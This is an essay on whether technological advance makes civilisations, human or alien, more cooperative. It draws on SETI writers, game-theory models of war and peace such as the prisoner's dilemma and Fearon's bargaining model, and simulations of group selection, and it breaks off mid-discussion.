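# Does technological progress make civilisations more cooperative?

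## What is the claim, and who has made it?

Many writers on humanity's long-term future and on possible intelligent life elsewhere believe that civilisations tend to become more cooperative as their technology advances. These writers include astronomers, journalists, novelists and philosophers. They usually argue that groups whose members work together and stay on decent terms with their neighbours outlast groups that live by attacking others. If so, a civilisation thousands or millions of years ahead of ours should be much more cooperative than we are, and so should our distant descendants.

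Cooperation here means acting for a joint benefit at some cost or risk to oneself. Aggression means using or threatening force to take from, subdue or destroy another group. With those meanings fixed, the view turns out to run together three claims that can be true or false separately:

- The widening claim: over human history, new technology has tended to increase the scale of cooperation, meaning the number of people who live under common rules that keep peace among them.
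- The survival claim: cooperative groups tend to outlast aggressive ones.
- The extrapolation claim: the pattern will hold for civilisations far more advanced than ours.

Some of these claims could be true while others are false. If states grew mainly because rulers with better weapons and roads conquered their neighbours, then technology widened cooperation, but aggressive groups outlasted the others. Or perhaps cooperative groups outlasted aggressive ones for ten thousand years because raiders had to fear revenge. A civilisation that could destroy its rivals in an afternoon would have no such fear, so the record on Earth would be a poor guide to its behaviour.

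All three claims appear in an essay by Albert Harrison, a psychologist, and Steven Dick, a historian of astronomy, which grew out of a 1999 symposium on what contact with aliens would mean for humanity over the next thousand years. They set out Harrison's theory that most advanced civilisations are peaceful, arguing that democracies have been replacing autocracies, that wars have become rarer and less intense, and that in mathematical models, nations last longer when they avoid belligerence and join defensive pacts. But they warn that the trends might be random variation that looks important because we happen to be living through it, and that even a real law of behaviour on Earth might not apply to societies we know nothing about. If the trends are random, the widening claim loses much of its support, and if the law applies only to humans, the extrapolation claim fails.

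### Cooperation with whom, and success at what?

An army is one of the most cooperative things people make. Each soldier would be safer at the back or at home, and the army works only because most of them hold the line, share what they have and sometimes die for people they met a few months earlier. They cooperate within their own group, possibly in order to burn down another group's city. Conquering empires rely on the same kind of cooperation on a larger scale. Rome needed tax collectors, road builders and reliable allies before it could subdue Gaul.

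Cooperation between groups need not grow when cooperation within them does. Peter Turchin, who studies the rise and fall of societies, argues in *Aliens*, a blog essay on first contact, that people suppressed violence inside their groups as they learned to cooperate on larger scales, while the wars between those groups grew bigger. The science writer Keith Cooper makes a similar point about other planets in Centauri Dreams' *SETI and Altruism* (2020), a dialogue with the site's editor, Paul Gilster. Cooper says a xenophobic civilisation might live at peace with its own species and be malevolent towards life everywhere else. He also suggests that a dictatorship might keep the peace by terror. People who stay peaceful because they fear the police are not cooperating in any sense that should reassure a visitor.

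Evidence that large, orderly societies have flourished concerns cooperation within groups. Drawing conclusions from it about how such societies treat outsiders requires a further argument, which writers on this subject often omit.

"Outlast" has a similar problem. A group can last a long time, spread over a lot of territory, or win its fights, and success at one does not guarantee success at the others. San Marino has survived as a tiny republic since the Middle Ages. The Mongols of the thirteenth century won most of their battles and built the largest contiguous empire in history, but it broke up into rival khanates within a century.

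The difference matters a great deal for aliens. In 2010 the physicist Paul Davies argued, in a newspaper essay quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Solar Sail Symposium in July* (2010), that any truly bellicose species would by now have either wiped itself out or taken over the galaxy. The first possibility is the survival claim. The second is that aggressors might spread further than anyone, which Davies can set aside only because nobody seems to have taken over the galaxy yet. But others are likely to meet a civilisation that spreads widely, so even if most long-lived civilisations were peaceful and stayed at home, the ones that others met could be very different.

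### The prisoner's dilemma

Cooperation can be difficult even when both sides gain from it. The standard explanation in game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, is the prisoner's dilemma. The original story is about two arrested suspects, but it works equally well with two neighbouring towns. Each year, each town either keeps the peace or raids the other, without knowing in advance what the other will do. Higher numbers mean that a town does better.

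| | Town B keeps the peace | Town B raids |
|---|---|---|
| **Town A keeps the peace** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **Town A raids** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B keeps the peace, A gets 5 by raiding and 3 by not raiding. If B raids, A gets 1 by raiding too and 0 by not raiding. Raiding is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. So both raid and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping the peace. This can happen even if neither town is wicked or stupid. The same structure can arise within a group. Two soldiers who both hold the line do better than two who both run, yet each may be safest running while the other holds.

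The towns are in a non-zero-sum interaction, where both sides can gain or both can lose, depending on what they do. The journalist Robert Wright named his book *Nonzero* (2000) after the idea and contrasts it with zero-sum games in the introduction, published separately as *The Storm Before the Calm* (2001). In a zero-sum game such as tennis or chess, one player's gain is the other's loss. The three astronauts trying to bring the damaged Apollo 13 spacecraft home were at the opposite extreme, since the outcome would be equally good or equally bad for all of them. Most of life falls somewhere in between. In the table, the two towns' scores add up to 6 if both keep the peace, 5 if only one raids and 2 if both do, so the towns can gain by cooperating, but a town can also gain by cheating. A non-zero-sum situation therefore makes mutual gain possible but doesn't guarantee it.

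Repetition can change the answer. Suppose the towns face each other again after each year with probability *w*, and each town keeps the peace until the other raids, then raids in every later year. A town that always keeps the peace can expect a total of 3/(1 − *w*). A town that breaks the peace gets 5 straight away and 1 in every later year, for an expected total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). With these numbers, keeping the peace is at least as good as breaking it when *w* is one half or more. Two selfish towns can therefore live in peace for a long time if each expects to face the other again.

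This is largely why game theory has been encouraging to people who hope for peaceful aliens, and Harrison and Dick cite the political scientist Robert Axelrod's 1984 work on the subject. But the calculation holds only if the victim of a raid is still there next year to hit back. If one raid can destroy a town, the raider gets its 5 and faces no retaliation.

### A short history of the idea

In *Visions of Human Futures in Space and SETI* (2017), the astronomer Jason Wright and the anthropologist Michael Oman-Reagan observe that science fiction often places alien species on a scale from primitive and violent to advanced and enlightened. They call this a holdover from nineteenth-century social evolutionism, the theory that all societies climb the same ladder, with Europe at the top. Social scientists have since dropped the theory. This origin does not make the modern claim false, but it is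 a reason to be suspicious of how natural the claim feels. The film *Mars Attacks!* (1996) satirises the claim when a scientist assures the American president that the Martians must be peaceful because their technology is so advanced.

Soviet writers based their version of the claim on Marx's theory of history, in which every society moves through fixed stages towards communism. Turchin, who grew up in the Soviet Union reading novels about first contact, recalls that the writers usually assumed anyone able to travel between the stars would also be socially and ethically advanced. This meant living under communism, with no classes, no state and plenty for everybody. The suspense came from whether the two sides could understand each other, and nobody doubted that the meeting would be friendly. Turchin thinks Marx's theory is thoroughly discredited. He also notes an equally optimistic alternative,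 in which every advanced society turns out to be democratic, free-market and benign.

In the West, the idea took hold among scientists involved in SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, and its best-known champion was the astronomer Carl Sagan. He thought it pointless to worry about an advanced civilisation's intentions, since its long survival probably meant that its members had "learned to live with themselves and others". Sagan's argument grew out of the nuclear arms race. The physicist and novelist David Brin, writing in Cato Unbound's *SETI, METI and the paradox of extraterrestrial life* (2014), describes how Sagan generalised from the danger on Earth to every species in the universe, arguing that those that did not cure themselves of aggression would wipe themselves out. In this self-destruction argument, technology eliminates the civilisations that stay aggressive rather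 than making any of them nicer. In a passage of *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) that Stafforini reproduces in *fermi paradox*, Sagan writes that some civilisations place limits on what may be done with their new powers and come safely through a "time of perils", while others perish.

Other SETI writers went further. The paper *Speculations on the First Contact* treats ethical change as necessary for any civilisation to get past its "technological adolescence", the period in which it could destroy itself and had not yet learned not to. In 1986 the futurist Allen Tough proposed that advanced beings follow a cardinal principle of avoiding unnecessary harm to younger civilisations. In *What Role Will Extraterrestrials Play In Humanity's Future?*, Tough reports that he searched the literature, thought hard about the question, and held mock meetings of a galactic association. He held two of them alone at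 home with a tape recorder and two with students at the University of Toronto, who played the aliens "with remarkable ease". The meetings were an inventive way to generate ideas, but they are worth close to nothing as evidence about aliens, and much of this literature has no better data.

People were still making the argument in 2010, when the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that visiting aliens might be dangerous. The SETI astronomer Jill Tarter replied that growing old as a civilisation "might require" outgrowing aggression. Davies went further and wrote that a civilisation millions of years old would have overcome any aggressive tendencies. Gilster, who quoted them both, preferred Tarter's caution for the sensible reason that nobody has encountered such a civilisation.

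Robert Wright reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument in *Nonzero*, a book about history. His argument rests on the widening claim, that new technologies keep creating chances for mutual gain and that people build the institutions needed to collect it. *Evolution's Hidden Purpose*, a review in The Wilson Quarterly, reports that Wright thinks this should lead to cooperation on a planetary scale. Wright calls the outcome our destiny but means only that it is very likely. He compares humanity to a poppy seed, which is in some sense meant to become a poppy but may end up on a bagel, and he accepts that we could still blow up the world.

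A more recent argument draws on *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), in which the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that violence has declined over the long run. Some longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do now, have taken that decline as a reason for optimism about humanity's future. Their optimism depends on a trend measured over a few thousand years of human history continuing for vastly longer, among descendants who may not resemble us much.

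### What turns on the answer

The answer affects what longtermists should work on. If technological progress reliably makes civilisations more cooperative, their main task is to help humanity survive the next few dangerous centuries, because whoever survives will probably build something good. If it does not, humanity could survive, spread across the galaxy and run it cruelly. In that case, the values and institutions people carry into the future deserve at least as much attention as their survival.

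The claim also bears on whether contact with aliens would be safe. In *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) point out that we have had radio for only about a century, so anyone we hear from is probably far ahead of us. The outcome of contact would then depend on what the aliens wanted, and we would almost certainly lose a fight. Baum and his colleagues suspect that aliens would be cooperative, partly because uncooperative civilisations may not last as long, but they note that evolution could well have produced uncooperative ones.

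Some people have already acted as if advanced civilisations are cooperative. In 1974 astronomers used the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to send a message towards a star cluster about 25,000 light years away. The geographer Jared Diamond called this suicidal folly, according to Skeptic, and likened it to the Inca emperor describing his wealth to gold-hungry Spaniards. Others have since wanted to send more messages. In *The Dangers of First Contact*, Brin complains that SETI supporters have generally taken it for granted that advanced civilisations are altruistic, and that a series of workshops on composing such messages assumed there was no serious danger. If they are wrong, sending a message could be dangerous, and nobody can recall a radio signal once it has been sent.

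## How could technology make groups more cooperative, or less?

Technology can make groups more cooperative by making trade between them worthwhile, even if the people themselves become no kinder. Suppose one village makes good pots and another, ten days' walk away, sits on a salt deposit. A load of salt is worth 10 more to the potters than to the people who dig it up, but carrying it costs 12, so nobody trades it. If somebody builds a boat that brings the cost down to 4, the villages have a gain of 6 to share.

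In *Nonzero*, Robert Wright argues that history advances because technology lets people play non-zero-sum games over greater distances, according to Joho the Blog's *[POPTECH] Our Non-Zero Future* (2003), a set of notes on one of his talks. Cheaper transport, communication and record-keeping make this possible by bringing more people within reach of each other.

The next step is to stop people cheating. In a small village everybody knows where a cheat lives, but in a city a buyer may never find the man who sold him bad grain. Experimental Theology (2006), a blog that summarises Wright's argument, describes much of what we call cultural progress as the invention of "trust technologies", which protect people who cooperate from people who would take advantage of them. Laws are an early example, and written contracts and standard weights serve the same purpose. With such protection, strangers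 can trade, lend and build things together, and so get more of the possible gains from cooperation.

The process then repeats, because a richer and denser population has more people to come up with the next invention, and they have reasons to try. According to The Wilson Quarterly, Wright thinks competition among people is enough to produce innovation, so societies would have grown more complex even without droughts or other outside shocks.

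Wright gives information technology a special role, partly because the game theorist Thomas Schelling told him that honest communication never makes sense in a purely zero-sum game. A chess player, for example, has no reason to announce her plan. People only need to tell each other the truth when their interests overlap at least partly, so the spread of writing, post and telephones suggests that people had many overlapping interests. But this does not show that the inventions increased the overlap, and they are also very useful for giving orders to an army.

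The usefulness of an institution doesn't explain why anyone would build it. Many useful things never get built because each person would rather somebody else did the work, and whoever builds the courts and roads may be a king who keeps most of the gains. FEE, a free-market foundation, says in its review of Wright's *Nonzero* that species like ours would construct institutions mainly to make ever larger gains from trade possible. Wright still needs to explain why good institutions appear and spread, and competition between groups is the most obvious explanation.

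### Dealing with the same people again

People can also keep each other honest without a court if they expect to meet again. Axelrod asked game theorists to submit computer programs to play the prisoner's dilemma against each other repeatedly. Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto won with tit for tat, which cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's last move. In extracts on Book Excerptise, a site of reading notes, Axelrod recalls that several entrants in his second tournament tried to improve on tit for tat. Rapoport entered it again, and it won again.

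The threat of punishing a raid for ever keeps the peace between the two towns in the prisoner's dilemma if *w*, the chance that they face each other again, is at least one half. Tit for tat needs a higher *w* because it stops punishing a town once that town stops raiding. Against it, a town could raid every other year and collect 5, then 0, then 5 again, for an expected total of 5/(1 − *w*²). Keeping the peace brings 3/(1 − *w*), which is at least as good only when *w* is two thirds or more.

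Technology can change these thresholds. If better roads make peace worth 4 a year to each town instead of 3, the threshold drops to one quarter for both strategies. Better records can also lower the threshold by exposing cheating sooner. Suppose the towns trade with the original payoffs, and a town needs two years to notice that its partner is short-changing it. The cheat collects 5 twice before the punishment starts, so even a partner who never forgives can deter cheating only if *w* is at least about 0.71. A ledger that reveals the cheating after one year brings the threshold back down to one half.

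Reputation also gives people a reason to cooperate when they will never meet again. If merchants write to each other about who cheats, a trader visiting a port for the last time still has something to lose by cheating there, because merchants at the next port will hear about it. The trader's incentive to be honest then depends on the chance of later dealing with anyone who knows what the trader did.

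Tit-for-tat and concern for reputation can also lead to conflict. If bandits from one town attack another and the victims blame the whole town, two towns playing tit-for-tat can go on retaliating in turn for as long as both survive. A small people may fight a war it expects to lose in order to gain a reputation for being hard to subdue. The political scientist James Fearon suggests that Finland and the Chechens did this against Moscow.

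Repetition also fails to sustain cooperation when the victim cannot hit back, as when a raid destroys a whole town. In Fearon's example, two gunslingers each prefer peace to a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, so they need a sheriff to keep the peace. This is one reason the scale of cooperation matters so much, since people who live under common rules have an authority to enforce them, while states usually do not.

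### Why a costlier war should be easier to avoid

States can live at peace without a government above them, and it is harder than it seems to explain why they ever go to war. Wars destroy things that both sides want, so both would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war ends in. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon explains what prevents such agreements, using a model in which war is a lottery that brings losses to both sides, whoever wins.

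Suppose A and B dispute a province worth 100. If they fight, A has a 0.6 probability of winning all of it, and the war costs each side 10. On average, fighting is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B, so both do better with any split that gives A between 50 and 70. If the war would cost each side 30 instead, fighting is worth 30 to A and 10 to B, and the range widens to between 30 and 90.

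In general, if the prize is worth 1, A wins with probability *p*, and the costs of war are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, the bargaining range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Its width is the sum of the two costs. Fearon measures these costs against the value of the prize, so the range also widens when there is less to win. More destructive weapons should widen it, as should trade that a war would interrupt.

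The result rests on three assumptions. The sides know that there is some true probability of winning, even if they disagree about what it is. They don't enjoy gambling, so they wouldn't prefer an even chance of the whole prize to a guaranteed half. And they can divide the prize, or make up the difference with money or concessions elsewhere. Fearon thinks that none of these is very demanding, which makes war more puzzling than most people assume. The lack of a world government to stop states from fighting doesn't explain why they would choose such a wasteful way to settle the matter.

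### Why costly wars happen anyway

Two sides can fail to reach a deal that both would accept, because each wants the best terms it can get and knows things about itself that the other does not.

Suppose war would cost A 10, and A thinks there is a three-in-four chance that it would cost B 20 and a one-in-four chance that it would cost B only 10. A can demand 70, which B will accept in either case, or 80, which B will accept if its cost is 20 but otherwise fight over. Demanding 80 gets A 80 three times out of four and a war worth 50 to A the rest of the time, for an average of 72.5. Since that is more than 70, A demands 80 and takes a one-in-four risk of a war that both sides would rather avoid.

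If every cost doubles, the safe demand becomes 80 and the bold one 100, but the bold one is worth 85 on average, so A still chooses it and takes the same one-in-four risk of war. If instead the costs had risen to 30 for A and either 30 or 40 for B, A would have played safe, since a certain 90 is better than an average of 82.5. In this example, making war costlier brings peace only when the costs grow faster than A's uncertainty about them. A new weapon that nobody has seen in action could easily increase both the costs and the uncertainty.

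A can't learn B's cost by asking, because B would say it was 10 whatever the truth, and A knows this. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already written to his ambassador in London predicting "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and Fearon says such warnings had little effect on what German leaders believed. To be convincing, a state has to do something a bluffer would not dare to do, such as mobilising its army, and that can start the war it was trying to prevent.

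Sometimes a state can't prove its strength to a rival without weakening itself. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. It had repeatedly offered compromises, and Russia might have accepted one if it had known what Japan knew. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims of strength, and Japan would have ruined its plan of attack by explaining it.

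### When one side is growing stronger

Two sides that know everything about each other can still go to war because of a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both fails because one side could not be trusted to keep it later. The most important case is a shift of power between them.

Suppose the disputed province yields 10 a year for ten years, again for a total of 100. A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war today, but B is building railways and factories, and from next year A's chance will be only 0.2. War costs each side 10, and the winner keeps the province for the remaining years.

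If A attacks now, it can expect 60 − 10 = 50. If A waits, it can get at most this year's whole yield of 10. Next year, nine years' yield will be left, worth 90, and B can expect 0.8 × 90 − 10 = 62 from a war. B will therefore never leave A more than 90 − 62 = 28. Waiting brings A at most 10 + 28 = 38, which is less than the 50 it can expect from attacking now, so A attacks.

War leaves B with 40 − 10 = 30, so a deal giving A 55 and B 45 over the ten years would be better for both. B would gladly promise this today, but it would have every reason to break the promise next year, and A can foresee that. Fearon stresses that the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, and need not fear an attack at all.

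Raising each side's losses from war to 30 might prevent this, depending on who sets the terms. If A could always get the best deal that B would accept, it could get up to 58 by waiting, compared with 30 by attacking, so the peace would hold. But in Fearon's model, the rising side, B, makes the demands. Next year A would lose more from a war than it could expect to gain, so B could take the whole province and leave A with only this year's 10. A would still do better to attack now. The larger losses make A less eager to fight now, but they also make its threat to fight next year less believable.

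Powell (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts of power can make bargaining fail in several kinds of conflict. Technology can cause such shifts. If one state industrialises thirty years before its neighbour, or expects to have a decisive weapon by next spring, the neighbour has a reason to attack before power shifts further. The historian A.J.P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon argues more cautiously that in 1914 fear of Russia's growing strength made German leaders readier to risk war, though they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

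Technology can also create the gunslingers' problem between states by rewarding whoever strikes first. Suppose the single prize is still worth 100 and war still costs each side 10, but A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first and only 0.45 if B does. A will then keep the peace only if it gets at least 65, and B will concede no more than 55. Both sides would still prefer some splits to war, but under every one of them at least one side would gain by attacking first. If war cost each side 30, any split giving A between 45 and 75 would hold.

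Fearon doubts that an advantage in striking first is often the whole cause of a war, since Europe's powers had lived at peace with the same military technology before July 1914. He also distinguishes technology that gives this advantage from technology that makes total victory and total defeat more likely. The second kind may make states more cautious if they care most about survival.

Some prizes are hard to share, such as the Spanish throne in 1870, which only one prince could take. But Fearon is unconvinced that indivisible stakes explain many wars. Rulers have often sold territory, as France did with Louisiana and Russia with Alaska, and Mafia families have reportedly drawn lots for building contracts to avoid fighting over them. Powell goes further and argues that even when a prize can't be divided, there is a range of bargains that both sides prefer to war. If so, the difficulty is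 getting the loser of a lottery to accept the result, which is again a commitment problem.

Keeping the peace can also be expensive. The lecture *The Causes of War* lists the costs of peace among the reasons rational states might fight. If two states must keep huge armies for ever to deter each other, one may decide that a single war would be cheaper.

### What better monitoring can fix

Inspectors, satellites and seismometers let states learn things that a rival would once have hidden. This should help when private information prevents cooperation, because a state no longer has to guess at its rival's strength. It should also help when a treaty fails because each side suspects the other of cheating. The United States and the Soviet Union used satellites to check compliance with their arms agreements from the 1970s onwards.

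Monitoring helps much less with the shift of power in the example above. A knows exactly how fast B is growing and can watch B break its promise next year, but by then A will be too weak to do much about it. Fearon says that a Russian promise of restraint in the Balkans would have failed for this reason even if it had been easy to monitor.

An agreement to limit the growth of power itself could help. If B agrees to limit its army and A can detect a violation while it is still strong enough to respond, B's promise becomes believable. Fearon points out that the rising side can have an incentive to accept such limits, since doing so may avoid an attack. Whether monitoring works depends on how quickly a side can arm. A rival would have plenty of warning of a ten-year naval programme but almost none of a weapon that can be ready in a week.

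### Competition decides what spreads

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, argues that people are often less free to choose what serves them best than the discussion so far suggests. Opponents of technological determinism, roughly the view that technology shapes society whatever people want, often say that a technology merely opens a door. Dafoe replied in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

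He argues that most groups can ignore a new technology until one group uses it to become richer or stronger. The others then have to copy that group or lose resources to it, and eventually all the groups that matter use the technology. This can happen even if nobody likes the outcome. A king may hate standing armies because they are expensive and sometimes depose kings, but he will probably raise one if his neighbour has one.

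The same pressure shapes institutions, including tax offices, schools and conscription. Japan's rulers had tightly restricted contact with the West for over two centuries when American warships arrived in 1853. Within a few decades Japan had railways, a conscript army and a modern bureaucracy. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that countries generally adopt new technology partly to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion.

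Dafoe's argument explains, as Wright's did not, why useful institutions spread even when nobody sets out to serve the common good. But "useful" here means useful for competing with other groups. Competition favours cooperation within a group when that makes the group richer or stronger, and it favours decent treatment of outsiders only when that does. A state that taxes its peasants harder to pay for more cannon may compete very well. Such competition is one form of between-group selection, in which traits spread because groups that have them grow, survive, conquer or are copied more than other groups.

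The criticalmaas essay *No True Scotland* points out, however, that sophisticated states sometimes fell to rivals without their technology, as when the Sea Peoples attacked at the end of the Bronze Age. Complex supply chains could leave a state more exposed to ecological shocks, and peoples without central bureaucracies sometimes prospered beside empires or outlasted them. Looking only at the societies that survived makes whatever they had seem like an advantage. The essay also doubts that more technologically developed societies were reliably more moral, even towards their own people, since many early states left most of their subjects shorter and less free. So even where competition did select for technology, it may not have selected for anything we would want.

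### Railways carry grain and soldiers

A sceptic could say that this proves very little, because the same tools serve trade, administration and conquest. Clerks use writing to draw up contracts and to list men for conscription. Sailors use radio to call for help, and generals use it to direct tanks. Ding and Dafoe (2023) write in *Engines of power* that general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer have arguably changed war more profoundly than narrower inventions like the aircraft carrier. The inventions that help commerce most may therefore also be the ones that help armies most.

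I think the objection is right about the tools and wrong about what follows.

A tool can help both trade and conquest but help one more than the other. In the example of the two towns that never forgive a raid, a railway might make peace worth 4 a year to each town instead of 3. The threshold for *w* would then fall from one half to one quarter. If the railway also let raiders carry off more, so that a successful raid brought 7 instead of 5, the threshold would return to one half. If a raid brought slightly less than 7, the threshold would stay below one half, and peace would be easier to sustain than it was before the railway.

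The historian Melvin Kranzberg said that technology is neither good nor bad, nor is it neutral. *War and Technology* (2009), an essay from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, takes this to mean that whether technology does good or harm depends on how people choose to use it. Dafoe would add that their rivals limit that choice. Either way, we can't tell much about whether a society will be peaceful just from knowing that it has railways. We would also need to know how much the railways add to the gains from trade and from conquest, how they change the cost of war, and how quickly they change who would win.

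Wright argues that conquest can widen cooperation too. In an interview reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Zerosum vs. Non-Zerosum Games*, he gives the example of tennis doubles, where partners win or lose together because they have opponents. People on the same side of a war are in a similar position. Radical Middle, a political newsletter, says the clash between zero-sum and non-zero-sum forces drives the whole process Wright describes. Wright may well be right, but including conquest makes his theory harder to test. If peaceful trade and violent conquest both count as progress towards larger societies, almost any history that ends in large societies will fit.

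The mechanisms do make different predictions about other things:

- **Wider chances for mutual gain:** The scale of cooperation should grow after large falls in the cost of transport, communication or record-keeping, and most people under the new institutions should end up better off. Growth that came mainly from conquest and left the conquered poorer would support the widening claim but not Wright's explanation of it.
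- **Repeated dealing and reputation:** Peace should be commonest between groups that expect to keep meeting, can tell who cheated, and can survive a betrayal. Groups that meet once, or that differ greatly in power, should behave worse.
- **The cost of war:** Wars should become rarer as they become costlier relative to the prize, unless uncertainty grows just as fast. The wars that still happen may be much more destructive.
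- **Commitment problems:** Wars should cluster around rapid shifts of power and large advantages in striking first, even between states that know each other well. Better monitoring should help most when it gives a state time to respond.
- **Military and economic competition:** Technologies and institutions that bring wealth or power should spread even where people dislike them, and groups that refuse them should tend to lose land or independence. Treatment of outsiders should improve only where it pays.

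## Why would competition between groups favour cooperation, and did it?

Darwin thought that a tribe whose members were always ready to help one another, and to sacrifice themselves for the common good, would beat most other tribes. But a brave man is also more likely to die in battle than one who hangs back and shares the winnings, so within each tribe the brave should become rarer. Between-group selection can make people more cooperative only if the success of cooperative groups outweighs the losses cooperators suffer within their groups.

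As Rebers and Koopmans explain in *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition* (2012), a group's customs can spread at the expense of others in three ways. First, the group may grow faster. The Hutterites, a Christian sect that holds its property in common, grew from a few hundred when they settled on the American prairie in the 1870s to around 50,000 today. Second, neighbours may copy a group that does well. Hundreds of medieval towns in central and eastern Europe adopted the town law of Magdeburg, although Magdeburg had not conquered any of them. Third, a group may defeat its neighbours in war. In the nineteenth century the Nuer of southern Sudan seized much of their Dinka neighbours' land, partly because their kinship system let them gather larger war parties.

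When groups spread through growth or imitation, competition between them can favour cooperation within a group without favouring aggression towards outsiders. The Hutterites, for example, are pacifists. Conquest favours both cooperation and aggression. Whether competition between groups also made people more aggressive towards outsiders therefore depends largely on which of these routes contributed most to the spread of cooperation.

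### How cooperators can lose in every group and still spread

Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, one with 80 cooperators and the other with 20. Each person's number of children is 1 plus the share of cooperators in their group, minus 0.2 if they cooperate. Children take after their parents.

| | First group | Second group | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperators at the start** | 80 of 100 (80%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
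| **Offspring per cooperator** | 1.6 | 1.0 | |
| **Offspring per non-cooperator** | 1.8 | 1.2 | |
| **Cooperators in the next generation** | 128 of 164 (78%) | 20 of 116 (17%) | 148 of 280 (53%) |

Cooperators do worse than their neighbours in both groups, so their share of each group falls. But their share of the whole population rises, because the group where most of them live grows much faster.

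The geneticist George Price found a general way to keep these accounts in the early 1970s. In words, the change in the overall share of cooperators, multiplied by the average number of offspring, is the sum of two terms. The first measures how strongly groups with more cooperators outgrow the rest. The second is the average change inside the groups, counting fast-growing groups more heavily. For groups that start out the same size, the Price equation is

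*W* Δ*P* = Cov(*w*<sub>g</sub>, *p*<sub>g</sub>) + E(*w*<sub>g</sub> Δ*p*<sub>g</sub>)

where *P* is the overall share of cooperators, *W* is the average number of offspring, *p*<sub>g</sub> and *w*<sub>g</sub> are the same quantities for a single group, Δ means the change over one generation, Cov is the covariance and E is the average over groups.

In the example, the groups' shares of cooperators are 0.3 above and below the average share, and their growth rates of 1.64 and 1.16 are 0.24 above and below the average of 1.4 offspring. The first term is therefore 0.3 × 0.24 = 0.072, and the second is −0.032. Their sum is 0.040. Dividing this by 1.4 gives a rise of about 0.029, so the overall share of cooperators goes from 50% to 53%.

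The result depends on the groups being very different. If they had started with 60 and 40 cooperators, the first term would have been 0.008 and the second −0.048, and the overall share would have fallen to 47%. Even with the original pair, if the groups never mix or split, the overall share of cooperators rises to about 60% in the fifth generation and then starts to fall, because the first group by then makes up most of the population and the share of cooperators within it is still falling.

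Something therefore has to keep groups different from each other while reducing how much people sacrifice by cooperating within them. Many researchers think culture does this. Newcomers often adopt the customs of the place they move to, and groups punish people who break the rules. Punishing is also a sacrifice, since one person confronts the cheat and everybody benefits, but Rebers and Koopmans note that the sacrifice is small once cheats are rare. The Price equation holds for any population, so it shows what would have to be true for competition between groups to favour cooperation, but not whether any of this happened.

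### Altruists who fight

In 2007 the economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles published a model in which altruism and hostility to outsiders evolve together. Each simulated person is either altruistic or selfish within their own group, and either tolerant or hostile towards other groups. Altruists give up resources to help their group. Hostile people miss out on the gains that tolerant people make from dealing with outsiders. When groups meet, hostility can lead to war, in which only people who are both altruistic and hostile will fight. Fighters may die, but the side with more of them tends to win, and the winners' children replace the losing side's dead.

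Parochial altruism is self-sacrifice for one's own group combined with hostility to outsiders. Each trait is a disadvantage without the other. Tolerant altruists make sacrifices for their group but never help it win a war. Selfish people who are hostile to outsiders lose the profits of trade and don't fight for their group. But a group with many hostile altruists gets into wars and tends to win them, so their hostility creates the conditions in which their altruism is an advantage.

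Most of the time, the simulated populations were dominated either by parochial altruists who fought frequent wars or by people who traded peacefully with outsiders but made no sacrifices for anyone. Tolerant altruists, which is what hopeful writers expect aliens to be, were never common for long.

Choi and Bowles chose settings for their model that they thought plausible for people living before states existed, but nobody knows how often such groups fought or how many people moved between them. The model shows that war could have made people more altruistic, but not that it did, and some researchers doubt that selection between groups could ever have been strong enough to have this effect.

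### Could group selection have been strong enough?

Pinker, one of the firmest sceptics, has written that "group selection has no useful role to play in psychology or social science". *The cancellation effect at the group level* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2020) quotes this line as one end of the range of opinion.

Part of his case, made in a 2012 essay, is that groups don't reproduce as organisms do. Natural selection explains complicated designs because organisms leave many copies of themselves with small random errors, and the best copies leave more copies of their own. An empire that wins a war usually just gets bigger. Its institutions also rarely come from blind trial and error, since somebody thought of them and argued for them. Calling the outcome "selection" therefore adds little to saying that the stronger side won.

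He also argues that people seldom sacrifice themselves for their group as bees do. They help relatives, or they help others to gain a good reputation or get something in return. Rulers fill their armies with conscripts, promise them loot and hang deserters, so a man who fights for them may have no special inclination to die for others.

The first argument only slightly weakens the widening claim, which depends on better-organised groups having spread, whatever we call the process. The second is more serious. If states won wars because they were better at forcing people to fight, competition may have rewarded effective coercion without making anyone more willing to help. Such a state can still widen the scale of cooperation, but victories won with terrified conscripts are poor evidence that cooperative people prevail.

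Akdeniz and van Veelen, who take no side in the wider dispute, found a different problem with most models, which let every group compete equally with every other. Real groups mostly compete with their neighbours, and a successful group's offshoots tend to settle nearby. Cooperative groups are therefore surrounded by other cooperative groups, which are the hardest to beat, while selfish groups have selfish neighbours. Biologists call this a cancellation effect because it partly cancels the advantage of being in a cooperative group.

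In the model, the groups form a ring. Within a group, selfish people are more likely than cooperators to reproduce. Groups with more cooperators are more likely to produce a new group, which replaces an existing one. In one version, the new group can replace any group in the ring, and in the other it nearly always replaces a neighbour. Now and then, two people from neighbouring groups swap places.

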